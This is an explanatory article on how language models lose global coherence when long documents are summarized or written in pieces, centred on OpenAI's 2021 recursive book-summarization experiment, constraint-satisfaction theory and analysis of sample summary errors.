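# Coherence of long documents read or written in pieces by language models

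## What is coherence in a long document, and why divide the work at all?

A text is coherent when its parts fit together and a reader can follow how. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People now use them to summarize and write whole books. Many systems built for this split the job into pieces, run the model on each piece, and combine the results, so the model never processes the whole book at once. This makes coherence harder to check, because nobody can spot a contradiction between chapter 2 and chapter 20 by reading only one of them.

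A *token* is the unit in which a model reads and writes, such as a short word, part of a long word, or a single character. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The *context window* is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. A *chunk* is a stretch of a document cut to a manageable size. A *step* is one call to a model, or one task for a person, that covers only a limited part of the material. The *view* of a step is everything available while it runs, and nothing outside the view can influence the step. The view can include more than the chunk itself. For example, a model that summarizes pages 5 and 6 of a novel may also receive summaries of pages 1 to 4, an outline, or notes on the characters.

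### Local coherence, global coherence and faithfulness

A text has *local coherence* when each sentence follows sensibly from the one next to it, as in these two sentences from chapter 20 of an imaginary novel: "Anna missed the last train. She walked home along the river and arrived with wet shoes." If chapter 2 placed Anna's house on an island that only a ferry can reach, both chapters could still read well, but the novel would lack *global coherence*, which requires its facts, causes, themes, proportions and resolution to hold together as a whole.

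*Faithfulness*, unlike coherence, is the agreement of a summary with its source. The summary "After missing her train, Anna walks home and finds her brother waiting on the doorstep" reads smoothly, but it is false if nobody is on the doorstep in the novel. A summary can also be accurate but incoherent. If an accurate summary of Anna's story mentioned both the island and the walk, it would repeat the story's contradiction. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) separated the two properties in their instructions to raters for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an experiment at the AI company OpenAI. Accuracy meant that everything in a summary reflected the original passage. To judge coherence, raters had to ignore the passage and ask whether the summary was confusing, ambiguous or illogical on its own.

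The distinction between local and global coherence comes from the psychology of reading. According to *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025), readers establish local coherence by connecting a new sentence with what they have just read, and global coherence by connecting it with relevant information that is no longer in short-term memory. The standard test uses pairs of stories that are identical except for one passage. In one version Mary is a vegetarian, and some sentences later she orders a cheeseburger. Psychologists found in 1993 that readers detect such a conflict immediately, even when the neighbouring sentences fit together.

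People also read in pieces. Working memory holds only a small portion of a text at a time, so readers maintain a running picture of the story and check new sentences against it. Reading in pieces can still be coherent if earlier facts, such as Mary's vegetarianism, remain available for later pieces.

Simple formulas make the contrast concrete. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), a paper on how people judge AI-written fiction, scores local coherence by turning each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averaging the similarity of neighbours. For a text of S sentences with vectors e₁ to e_S, that is:

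C_local = (1 / (S − 1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁)

For global coherence the paper describes each of M sections by its mix of topics, tᵢ, and averages over every pair of sections, however far apart:

C_global = (2 / (M(M − 1))) × Σ cos(tᵢ, tⱼ), for all i < j

A novel of 30 chapters has 29 pairs of neighbouring chapters but 435 pairs altogether, so a process that compares only neighbours misses 93% of the pairs in which two chapters could clash. The formula is still a crude measure of global coherence. It would score the chapter in which Mary refuses meat and the chapter in which she orders a burger as a good match, because both are about food. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which a locally fluent passage can fail globally: it can contradict itself, its causes and effects can fail to match, or its topics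 can drift apart. A measure of topic similarity can detect only the third of these.

### One tree, two directions

Both main ways of dividing a long document use a tree with the full text at the bottom and a very short version at the top.

*Recursive summarization* works from the bottom of the tree to the top. The procedure Wu and colleagues used summarizes a text directly if it is short enough. Otherwise, it cuts the text into chunks, summarizes each one, joins the summaries, and treats the result as a new text to summarize. It stops when one summary of the whole remains. Only the steps at the bottom use the author's own words, since every step above them works on summaries.

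In *hierarchical generation*, a model works down the tree by writing a plan, then expanding each part into a more detailed plan or finished text. In their survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) call the general idea of using a global plan to guide word-by-word writing "plan-then-generate".

Suppose the document is a 100,000-word novel and each level of the tree is a tenth as long as the level below.

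| Level | Total length | Summarizing (read upward) | Writing (read downward) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 100 words | One summary of the novel | One premise |
| Second | 1,000 words | 10 summaries of groups | 10 chapter plans |
| Third | 10,000 words | 100 summaries of passages | 100 scene plans |
| Bottom | 100,000 words | 100 passages by the author | 100 finished scenes |

Both directions take 111 steps, and no step has to read more than 1,000 words on the way up, or write more than that on the way down. That is 1% of the novel. Real trees are less regular, but the proportions are realistic. Wu and colleagues aimed to shrink the text by a factor of five to ten at each level, and their books averaged about 200 bottom-level passages.

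Summarizing a long document in stages loses information, because a detail left out of a passage summary is missing from every later stage. Writing one from a plan requires adding information. A 100-word scene plan leaves most of a 1,000-word scene undecided, and scenes written in separate steps may fill in the missing details inconsistently. A checker can always compare a summary with its source, but it can compare a new chapter only with the plan and whatever other chapters exist by then.

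### The practical reason: length

In 2021 there was little choice but to divide the work. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could take 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,200 to 1,600 words. The books they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. At Google's conversion rate, that is about 125,000 to 170,000 tokens, or 60 to 80 times what the models could take at once.

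Reading capacity then grew much faster than writing capacity. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini 1.5 models could read a million tokens, enough for several novels, but write only about 8,000, the length of a short story. The 2.5 models raised the output limit to 64,000 tokens and kept the input limit the same.

By late 2026 a context window of a million tokens was common among leading models, and output limits had started to catch up. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 for all four of the company's latest Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's flagship model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input, and the same maximum output. Since 128,000 tokens is roughly 77,000 to 102,000 words, a single call can in principle return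 a novel of ordinary length. Some new models still allow less output, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a maximum of 64,000 tokens.

The largest jump came with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, reports an output limit of one million tokens, up from 64,000, and notes that the model therefore has less need to split its work into separate sessions. The figure needs a qualification, which 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, supplies: the input, the model's preliminary reasoning and the output all share one window of a million tokens. A long source leaves less room for a long result. (Kumari also credits Claude Opus 5.5 with 300,000 output tokens, against Anthropic's 128,000. The likely explanation is a special mode: Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives 300,000 for that model, but only in a beta version of its service for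 processing requests in batches.)

For one ordinary novel, then, the hard limit has mostly gone, but it remains for a long series or an archive. Dividing a text also reduces computation. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which relate every token to the others through a mechanism called attention, and Wyatt and colleagues point out that the work of attention grows with the square of the length. Reading n tokens at once takes on the order of n² operations. Cutting them into k equal chunks takes k × (n/k)², which is n²/k, so a hundred chunks need about a hundredth of the attention work. The total saving is smaller, since attention is only part of the computation and the merging steps add some work back.

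A model may also make poor use of a text that fits in its window. Wyatt and colleagues note that Gemini 1.5 found a planted fact in a long text more than 99% of the time, while models still had trouble writing coherent summaries of long documents. That evidence dates from 2024 and concerns models several generations old. De Langis and colleagues found a related weakness in texts too short for length to matter. They asked six openly available models to rate the coherence of 25 pairs of very short stories on a seven-point scale. For four of the six, the average ratings of the sound and contradictory versions differed by less than one point. These models were also modest by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. It does show that a model can have both halves of a contradiction in view and still fail to recognize it.

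For writing, some researchers see a reason to plan that would survive even an unlimited window. A language model assigns a probability to a text one token at a time, each given the tokens before it:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

No term in this product represents where the text is going. Wyatt and colleagues argue that generation therefore proceeds locally, with no commitment to a global plan, and that small early errors can grow into serious incoherence later. Their survey also includes some evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because researchers have recovered from a model's internal states the tokens it will produce two or three places ahead. Planning a long document requires looking much further ahead, but many current models reason before they answer and can draft an outline as they do so, within a single call. The argument therefore supports having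 a plan more strongly than it supports giving each part of the plan to a separate step.

### The supervisory reason: people cannot check everything

Wu and colleagues chose book summaries because they wanted a task whose results are hard for people to judge. Training a model on human feedback requires people to say which outputs are better, and they can't properly judge a summary of a book without reading the book. Raters needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarize it, which together was over 50 times as long as a single small task in the tree. For a passage at the bottom level, a rater needed about two and a half minutes to read the text and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. The human time needed for 100,000 small judgments and model answers would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

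*Scalable oversight* is the general problem of how people can keep giving useful judgments of an AI system's work when that work is too long or too specialized for them to check directly. One proposed solution, *task decomposition*, splits a task into subtasks whose answers would help a person do or judge the whole, then splits those again until each is small enough to handle. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one subtask of writing a research report on climate change is to find the most promising interventions, and one subtask of that is to find out how effective it is to reduce food waste.

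OpenAI's own account of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), adds that dividing the work helps readers find the source of an error. Every intermediate summary is kept, so a reader can trace an event in the final summary back down the tree to the passage it came from.

This reason for dividing the work still holds, while the limit on length matters less than it did. A model with a window of a million tokens can take in a novel in one call, but a person still needs 12 hours to read it.

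Small judgments can miss errors from earlier steps, however. Wu and colleagues told their raters to compare each summary only with the text the model had directly received. A rater who approves a summary of ten summaries has confirmed only that it matches those ten. If one of them wrongly puts Anna's brother on the doorstep, the merged version can repeat the mistake and still be rated fully accurate. The researchers would have preferred to let raters and models go back to the original text where necessary, but the context windows of the time were too short, and the change would have complicated the raters' work.

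Dividing the work therefore relies on good steps adding up to a good document. In the 2021 experiment, the complete book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating as summaries were combined. Some accumulation follows from the number of steps alone. If each of 111 steps independently had a 99% chance of being free of error, the chance that all of them were would be about 33%. Better models can lower the error rate, and better checking can catch some of the remaining errors.

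It is less clear what either can do when no step contains an error. Every chapter may follow its plan and every summary may match its input, yet the story may still have Anna walk home when her home is on an island. Researchers dispute whether such cases show a limit of dividing the work or only a poor way of dividing it, and Wu and colleagues left open how many natural tasks can be divided well. The underlying question is whether a document is good if every step goes well.

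## Which errors can no single step detect?

If Anna lives on an island in chapter 2 but walks home in chapter 20, a model can detect the conflict only in a step whose input includes both facts.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes this idea precise by defining a *minimal unsatisfiable subset* as a group of statements that can't all be true, but can be if any one is removed. In Anna's case, the two statements are that only a ferry reaches her house and that she walks home. (Seeing the conflict also requires knowing that people can't walk on water, but a model has that knowledge at every step.) A *global inconsistency* is a minimal group whose statements come from distant parts of a document. A step can detect it only if its input includes every statement in the group, either in the original words or in a summary or note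 that kept the detail. If one is missing, the rest are compatible by definition, so even a perfect reader would find no contradiction among them.

It can also be impossible to say which statement is the mistake. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, a study of plot holes, count a statement φ as a continuity error if the rest of the story, F, implies its opposite:

F \ {φ} ⇒ not φ

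The walk meets this definition, but so does the island. An author could repair either chapter.

### A novel of 40 chapters

Suppose a model writes a 40-chapter novel one chapter at a time, and its context at each step contains only the current chapter and the two before it. The novel has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of chapters. The steps cover 39 pairs of adjacent chapters and 38 pairs with one chapter in between, for a total of 77 pairs, or about 10%. No step includes both chapters of any of the other 703 pairs, such as chapters 2 and 20.

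A longer view helps, but much less with conflicts that involve three chapters:

| Chapters in view | Pairs seen together (of 780) | Triples seen together (of 9,880) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 77 (10%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| 10 | 315 (40%) | 1,200 (12%) |
| 20 | 570 (73%) | 4,560 (46%) |
| 40 | 780 (100%) | 9,880 (100%) |

Most pairs of chapters contain nothing that could clash, so the table counts blind spots and not expected errors.

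Summaries of earlier chapters can help a step detect errors it would otherwise miss, if they keep the relevant details. Suppose each round of summarizing keeps any given minor detail with probability 0.8, independently of the others. After two rounds, both facts in a conflicting pair survive 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and all three in a conflicting triple survive 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

### Three statements that clash only together

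Checking every pair of chapters would still miss some errors. Suppose the novel contains these three facts:

- Anna is older than Ben (chapter 1).
- Ben is older than Clara (chapter 15).
- Clara is older than Anna (chapter 30).

Suppose one chapter of a 40-chapter novel says Anna is older than Ben, another says Ben is older than Clara, and a third says Clara is older than Anna. Any two of these statements can be true together. If Anna is 50, Ben 40 and Clara 30, the first two are true, and similar ages fit each of the other pairs. No ages fit all three. A checker with perfect judgment could therefore compare all 780 pairs of chapters and approve the novel. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for machine-written fiction that compares extracted passages two at a time, so it could miss a contradiction like this one.

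A good note would make this error detectable. If a step that has the facts from chapters 1 and 15 writes "Anna is older than Clara" in the notes, then chapter 30 contradicts a single line there. This is difficult because a step has to draw that conclusion, or keep both facts, before there is any sign that Clara's age will matter.

Larger groups of statements can also conflict even though every pair is compatible. He and colleagues prove that such a set of N(N − 1)/2 statements exists for any N of at least 3. Their construction uses graph colouring, which an inn with three bedrooms can illustrate. Four guests sleep there on the same night, and six scattered remarks each establish that a different pair of guests did not share a room. The six remarks cannot all be true, because the guests would need four rooms, but any five of them can be.

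In He and colleagues' most extreme example, every statement affects the answer. A story version would be a 40-chapter book in which each chapter says whether somebody flips a lamp's switch once or leaves it alone, and the last page says the lamp is as it was at the start. The book is consistent only if the number of flips is even, so a step that sees only 39 of the chapters cannot check this. But a reader who goes through the chapters in order can check it by keeping a note of one fact, whether the lamp currently differs from how it began.

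It is hard to say how often real documents contain conflicts among three or more statements. In one of He and colleagues' main tests, every planted conflict is between just two statements. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) gives a three-way example: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT, which received the claims two at a time, sometimes gave a lower consistency rating to the pair about flat planets and the flat earth. It may have used background knowledge that the earth's sky is blue, but such knowledge would not help it detect a conflict about Clara's age.

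Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, generated hundreds of three-document conflicts. In their main example, the Smith family always takes winter holidays in the tropics according to one document, skis every winter according to another, and takes only one holiday a year, in winter, according to the third. Models from the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families were generally worse at detecting such conflicts than contradictions between two documents. However, human annotators recognized a conflict in only 17 of 40 triples. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign of how subtle the conflicts are, but some of the triples may not conflict at all. The Smiths could live near a ski slope and ski every winter without taking a holiday to do it. Another published example combines two identical descriptions of a painter with a document about his total devotion to a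 single pursuit, and all three are compatible.

### Local and global consistency in constraint satisfaction

Computer scientists have long studied the same gap between parts and whole in *constraint satisfaction problems*. Such a problem has variables (the three ages), possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together (Anna's age must exceed Ben's). A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

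Dechter (1992), in *From local to global consistency*, calls an assignment of values to some of the variables *locally consistent* if it satisfies every constraint among those variables. A problem is *globally consistent* if every locally consistent assignment can be extended to a full solution. In Dechter's example, seven variables can each take the value a, b or c, and linked variables must follow alphabetical order. Giving a to the first, b to the second and c to the seventh breaks no constraint among those three, but another variable has to fall between b and c, and none of the three allowed values does.

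A writer working chapter by chapter can get stuck in the same way. Each chapter fixes facts that are compatible with the earlier ones, until a later chapter has no acceptable option. If the plan were globally consistent, a writer who respected every earlier choice could always continue.

Local checks are enough for some problems. The basic case, according to Dechter's encyclopedia entry *Constraint Satisfaction*, is a problem whose links form a tree, with no loops. Comparing linked variables two at a time is then sufficient, as long as each comparison passes on the values it rules out. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) gives the equivalent result for databases. When the links form a loop, local checks can miss a contradiction, as an example from *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (2020) shows. Let A, B and C each be 0 or 1, and require A = B, B ≠ C and A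 = C. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three.

The ages of Anna, Ben and Clara also form a loop. The theorem is about how the facts connect, so it makes no difference that the system divides the novel into a tree to organize its steps. Loops are common among the facts in novels. For example, two sisters may share a mother, a house and an alibi.

For problems with loops, Dechter proved how much local checking is always enough. Suppose each variable has at most k possible values and each constraint involves at most r variables. If every locally consistent assignment to k(r − 1) or fewer variables can be extended to any one further variable, the problem is globally consistent. For yes-or-no facts constrained in pairs, this means checking groups of up to three. For ages from 0 to 99, also constrained in pairs, it means checking groups of up to 101, which is too large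 to be useful in practice, although many problems need only far smaller groups.

Algorithms that enforce local consistency derive new constraints and add them to the problem. The note "Anna is older than Clara" is one such constraint.

He and colleagues point out that if someone splits an inconsistent set of statements in two, either one part is inconsistent by itself, or both parts are consistent and the conflict is between them. Separate verdicts on the parts can never rule out a conflict between them. Word counts, by contrast, can be taken chapter by chapter and added up. To check consistency, the steps have to pass on facts as well as verdicts. He and colleagues' method does this by keeping one part as background while it searches the other.

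### Limits of the condition

A model can miss a conflict between statements even when all of them are in its context, as de Langis and colleagues found with very short stories. Sclar and colleagues planted continuity errors in short stories averaging 731 words and asked models whether each story had one. The best model was right 76% of the time, the same as a group of undergraduate English majors. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best result was 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All of these stories fitted easily into the models' context windows. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better.

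He et al. tested newer models on a related task, giving each model about 30 claims at once and asking it to select the largest consistent set. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, kept only 57% of the sound claims in one dataset but 98% in another. A method that used the same model to search for small conflicting groups kept 97% and 96%, respectively. Since the full list was in view each time, the 57% reflects trouble locating conflicts, which seems to depend heavily on the material.

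A partial view can also produce false alarms. Suppose a bridge to Anna's island opens in chapter 12. A step that sees only chapters 2 and 20 will report a contradiction that the novel has already resolved. Sclar and colleagues observed this problem with a program that compared every pair of sentences in a story. The program almost never identified the right sentences, partly because it flagged pairs that the rest of the story reconciled. The theory of He and colleagues assumes that adding statements can never remove a conflict. That holds in strict logic, but readers assume that things in a story stay the same until they learn of a change. A step therefore needs both the conflicting facts and some assurance that nothing elsewhere explains them.

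Summaries can create the same problem by leaving out the explanation. In one fairy tale that Sclar and colleagues used, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon is still asleep when he chases the prince.

### Kinds of global error

Contradiction is only one way a long document can fail as a whole. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of failure and three possible remedies. A second reading here means another pass through the document in pieces, with each step given notes on the whole document.

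| Kind of error | Invented case | Longer view | Better summary | Second reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict between two distant facts | Ben cannot swim in chapter 3 and swims across a bay in chapter 33. | Yes, if it spans both chapters | Yes, if it keeps the fact | Yes, if the notes include the later fact |
| Conflict among several facts | The three ages | Yes, if it spans all three chapters | Yes, if it keeps or combines the facts | Yes, if the notes include the other facts |
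| Detail whose importance shows only later | A summary omits the stopped clock in chapter 4, so the solution in chapter 38 comes from nowhere. | Yes, if it spans both chapters | Only by luck | Yes |
| Pattern too faint in any one place | In 20 chapters Clara leaves soon after her husband arrives, and a summary calls the marriage happy. | Yes, if it covers most of the book | Only if it collects such signs | Yes, if the steps know what to look for |
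| Promise never kept | A stranger leaves a sealed letter in chapter 5, and nobody ever opens it. | Only if it reaches from the promise to the end | Yes, if it lists open promises | Yes, with the same list |
| Repetition or bad proportion | Nine chapters end with Anna watching the rain, or the voyage takes 25 chapters and the war takes one. | Yes, if it covers the repeats or the whole book | Only if it records endings and lengths | Yes, with the same records |

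"Yes" means that the remedy could reveal the error, not that a model would necessarily notice it.

The stopped clock is difficult because, when a step summarizes chapter 4, nothing marks the clock as more important than a hundred other objects. Wu and colleagues raised this problem with mystery novels in mind. A step can also misread a passage that later text would clarify, as when their model mistook a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. A system that writes a novel has an advantage with the clock, since its plan can mark it as important before chapter 4 is written.

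Wu and colleagues thought that a model might learn to divide a book better than their fixed procedure did, and that this could help with some errors. They were more pessimistic about faint patterns, because it might not help when each sign of growing love or resentment is too minor for a chapter summary. One possible remedy is to have the model answer a specific question at every step, such as how Clara and her husband treat each other, but someone has to know that the question is worth asking.

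If a story introduces a letter that nobody ever opens, the storyline is left unresolved, but no passage contradicts another. Somebody could still open the letter on the last page, so a step can detect the error only if the text it reads or its notes cover every later chapter. *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification* (2023) therefore treats unresolved storylines separately from continuity errors. The task for a continuity error is to identify the sentence that causes it, while the task for an unresolved storyline is to estimate how much of the story is missing. If a story of n sentences needs m more, the answer is m / (n + m). The paper acknowledges that this second task is less well defined, because people can disagree about what a complete story would include.

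Repetition and bad proportion involve no false or missing statement, so lists of consistency errors tend to omit them. Li and colleagues' 19 types include abandoned plot elements but not repetition or bad proportion. Ordinary summaries also often fail to reveal them. A summarizer would probably drop the rain at the end of each chapter as unimportant, and a summary of the whole plot might give the voyage and the war a sentence each. Bad proportion is easier to find than repetition because a word count for each storyline would show it.

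## What happened when a model summarized whole novels by recursion?

In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-3 to summarize books by recursion, then paid people to read 40 new books in full and grade the summaries. The models are now several generations out of date, but the experiment is still worth studying closely because the paper documents every stage from the first passage to the final summary, along with complaints from people who knew the books.

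### The tree for one book

A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at a chapter or paragraph break. A single model then wrote every summary in the tree:

| Step | What it summarizes | Longest summary allowed | Steps per book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| First merge | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
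| Second merge | Up to 8 first-merge summaries | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| Final merge | 2 to 8 second-merge summaries | 384 tokens | 1 |

The paper does not give the number of second merges, but 20 summaries in groups of up to eight would make three. A few books needed another level of merging.

A book of 200 such passages has 120,000 tokens. If the final step reads the maximum of eight summaries, at about 192 tokens each, it reads 1,536 tokens, or a little over 1% of the book's length. The summaries could be longer, but their typical lengths were much closer to 192 tokens than to the limit. With only three summaries from the second round of merging, the final step would read around 600 tokens of model-written text, equal to 0.5% of the book's length.

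OpenAI's public demonstration included *Romeo and Juliet*, and Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts at each stage. The play is short enough to need one fewer level of summarization.

| Text | Words | Share of the play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The play | 25,433 | 100% |
| 72 summaries of sections | 5,809 | 23% |
| 7 summaries of those summaries | 692 | 2.7% |
| Final summary | 116 | 0.5% |

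The text shrinks most, by a factor of 8.4, at the first merge. There the model chooses what matters in the play without seeing the play.

At each step, the model receives the text to be summarized along with earlier summaries from the same depth, meaning the same number of levels below the final summary. Wu and colleagues call these earlier summaries the "previous context". The model gets as many as fit, with the oldest dropped first. With a window of 2,048 tokens, a passage of 600 and 128 reserved for the answer, about 1,300 tokens remain, enough for ten earlier summaries at full length or twenty at half length. In a 40-chapter novel of 200 passages, the model reads each passage with summaries of only the previous two to four chapters.

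The researchers also tried supplying the original text of earlier passages, but this worked less well because it filled the context window too quickly. Passing summaries forward can spread errors to later summaries at the same level, as well as to higher levels. If the summary of one passage gives a character the wrong name, the model treats that name as fact in the next ten steps. The previous context also never includes anything from later in the book.

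Developers can run the same procedure by prompting an ordinary model, and Chrome for Developers' *Scale client-side summarization in small context windows* still recommends doing so when the context window is small. The 2021 experiment also trained a model for the task.

### A reward for each step, but none for the book

Training began with imitation. Raters wrote summaries, and the model learned to produce similar ones, a method called *behavioural cloning*. Next, the model wrote two summaries of the same input and a rater chose the better one. From many such choices a second model, the *reward model*, learned to give each summary y of an input x a score r(x, y). The difference between two scores predicts which summary a rater will prefer:

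log [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Equal scores give each summary a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the higher one 73%. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusted the summarizing model so that its summaries scored higher. Since the scores are only estimates, a model can drift toward odd texts that happen to score well. The training therefore subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version:

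R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current model writes y when given x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In most runs β was 0.02.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an earlier project that used this method on short posts. The model wrote one summary of each post and received a reward for it, so the reward applied directly to the final result. A book takes more than 200 summaries, and Wu and colleagues treated each as a separate task, with no reward passing from one step to another.

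In a mystery where a stopped clock in chapter 4 explains the crime in chapter 38, a passage summary that omits the clock but covers everything else can earn a high score. A rater may later find the final summary puzzling and mark it down. That low rating trains the model to write better final summaries from the same inputs, but not to include the clock in the passage summary. Rewarding passage summaries for their effect on the final summary would have required judgments of whole books, which the project had set out to avoid.

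The gap was wider still because raters judged each summary only against that step's direct input. This can work in principle for checking accuracy. If the book supports every claim in the lower-level summaries, and those summaries support every claim in the final one, then the book supports the final summary. The same method doesn't work for checking importance. If ten summaries all omit the clock, the rater of the merged summary can't know it is missing. Nobody in the training process judged whether the final summary had picked out what mattered in the book.

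Raters also had a harder task when they found the input summaries less coherent, and they agreed with each other less. The training signal was therefore noisiest near the top of the tree, where the summaries have to give a coherent account of the whole story.

Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let raters and models go back to the original text. The task at every step would then have been to summarize the full stretch of the book covered by that step, with the lower summaries only as an aid. The reward model for the final step would have scored the real goal, the quality of a summary of the book. They thought this design would be especially attractive with a model that could answer questions about the text.

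The researchers trained the model in stages, because rating merges of nonsensical summaries would waste people's time. They started with the opening passages of each book, then added the first merge above them, and only later moved to the whole tree. Each improvement in the passage summaries changed the inputs to the merging steps, so those steps always worked on texts somewhat unlike the ones in their training. Even so, further training on passages generally improved the ratings of the first merges.

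### Forty new books

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to appear in its training data. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and graded the model's summaries and each other's on a scale of 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

The choice of new books mattered because the model could use its memory of older books to fill gaps in the text it was shown. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in *Harry Potter*, including Voldemort, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. One of the test books was a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, and the model added characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A summary of a famous book can therefore make the recursive method seem to capture the whole book better than it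 does.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% received a 5. Roughly four in five therefore scored below 5, and the model's average was well below the human one. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone for the model with 175 billion parameters, but the benefit was smaller for the model with 6 billion.

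Accumulated errors are probably the main reason whole-book summaries scored lower than any individual step. But raters also judged the two by different standards. Those who scored a step saw only its input, so they couldn't notice a missing theme as someone who had read the book could. The step scores would therefore have looked too good even if merging had added no new errors.

One version of the model trained only on the opening passages of each book (typically 10 to 13, or about 5 to 7% of a 120,000-token book) and the single merge above them. It summarized whole books about as well as the version trained on every level of the tree. This is useful for supervision, because judging a small piece near the beginning was enough to teach a skill that carried over to the rest. But training on the upper levels, where the story comes together, brought no measurable gain, which is less encouraging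 for coherence. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

The researchers could not explain this. They had done little to tune the largest models, and the inputs at the upper levels were poor. Passages made up only about a third of the training tasks but about 90% of the steps in a real tree, so the sampling may also have been unbalanced. They couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck in the training runs either. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether well-executed training at the top would help.

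The summaries also depended on where the book was cut into passages, not only on the story. Moving the cuts produced significantly different summaries of the same book, even with random word choice switched off. The paper does not specify whether the differences were in wording or substance.

The best model also led the BookSum benchmark, beating earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference summary. The text scored was the set of summaries one level below the final one, joined together. ROUGE measures whether the right material is present but barely measures whether it forms a coherent story.

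### What readers of the books found wrong

Wu and colleagues say that the model's summaries often read like a list of events, although the instructions asked for larger arcs and themes "rather than just listing a series of events". The paper lists the raters' complaints roughly by frequency and severity, and confusion between characters comes first. The model assigned actions to the wrong people, misstated relationships, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. Raters found that it kept unimportant fragments and lost the point of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The raters also noticed a bias toward earlier material and trouble with flashbacks and changes of scene.

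The paper includes five sample summaries, one for each overall rating from 2 to 6, that illustrate these faults. The researchers drew each at random from the books with a summary at that rating, and printed the best human-written summary alongside.

The model's summary of *In an Instant* (rated 2) contradicts itself. A camper crashes and kills Mo, but a few sentences later Mo is at a wedding, where she notices her mother standing alone and sends Kyle over to dance with her. In the human summary, the crash kills Finn, who watches over her family as a ghost, while her friend Maureen survives and falls in love with Kyle. The model's summary mentions neither Finn nor a ghost. The model probably put Mo's name where Finn's belonged at a lower step in the tree. But it wrote both contradictory statements in one short text at the final step, so it didn't need to see more of the book to notice the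 problem. A better model might have caught this error with the same tree.

*Transcendent Kingdom* (rated 3) tells the story of Gifty, a neuroscientist, and moves back and forth in time. In the human summary, she has one brother, Nana, a basketball player who becomes addicted to painkillers after an injury and dies of an overdose. The model's summary opens with a brother called Buzz dying of a heroin overdose three months after the parents arrive in America. It later describes Nana's career, injury and fatal overdose without explaining who he is. The model seems to have turned one death, which the book recounts at two points and under two names, into two deaths. Correcting this would require a step whose input includes both accounts and the fact that both names belong to the same man.

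The model's summary of *The Vanishing Half* (rated 4) gets many events right and mentions that Stella has lied to her husband about her family, but it leaves out why. The human summary explains that she is hiding her Black ancestry from her white husband, a secret that connects the events and accounts for her fear of discovery.

*Big Summer* (rated 5) is a murder mystery, so it is a fair test of the worry that summaries will lose clues whose importance shows only later. The model did better than that worry suggests. Its summary includes the old exam scandal and names the killer, Leela Thakoon, perhaps because a mystery usually repeats its important clues when the detective explains the crime, which gives later steps another chance to include them. But the human summary introduces Leela in its first sentence, as the designer whose clothes the heroine agrees to promote. The model's summary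 begins with a job at a fashion company but doesn't mention Leela until the end, so it keeps the clue without linking it to the solution. It then stops with Leela pointing a gun, although in the book the heroine overpowers her.

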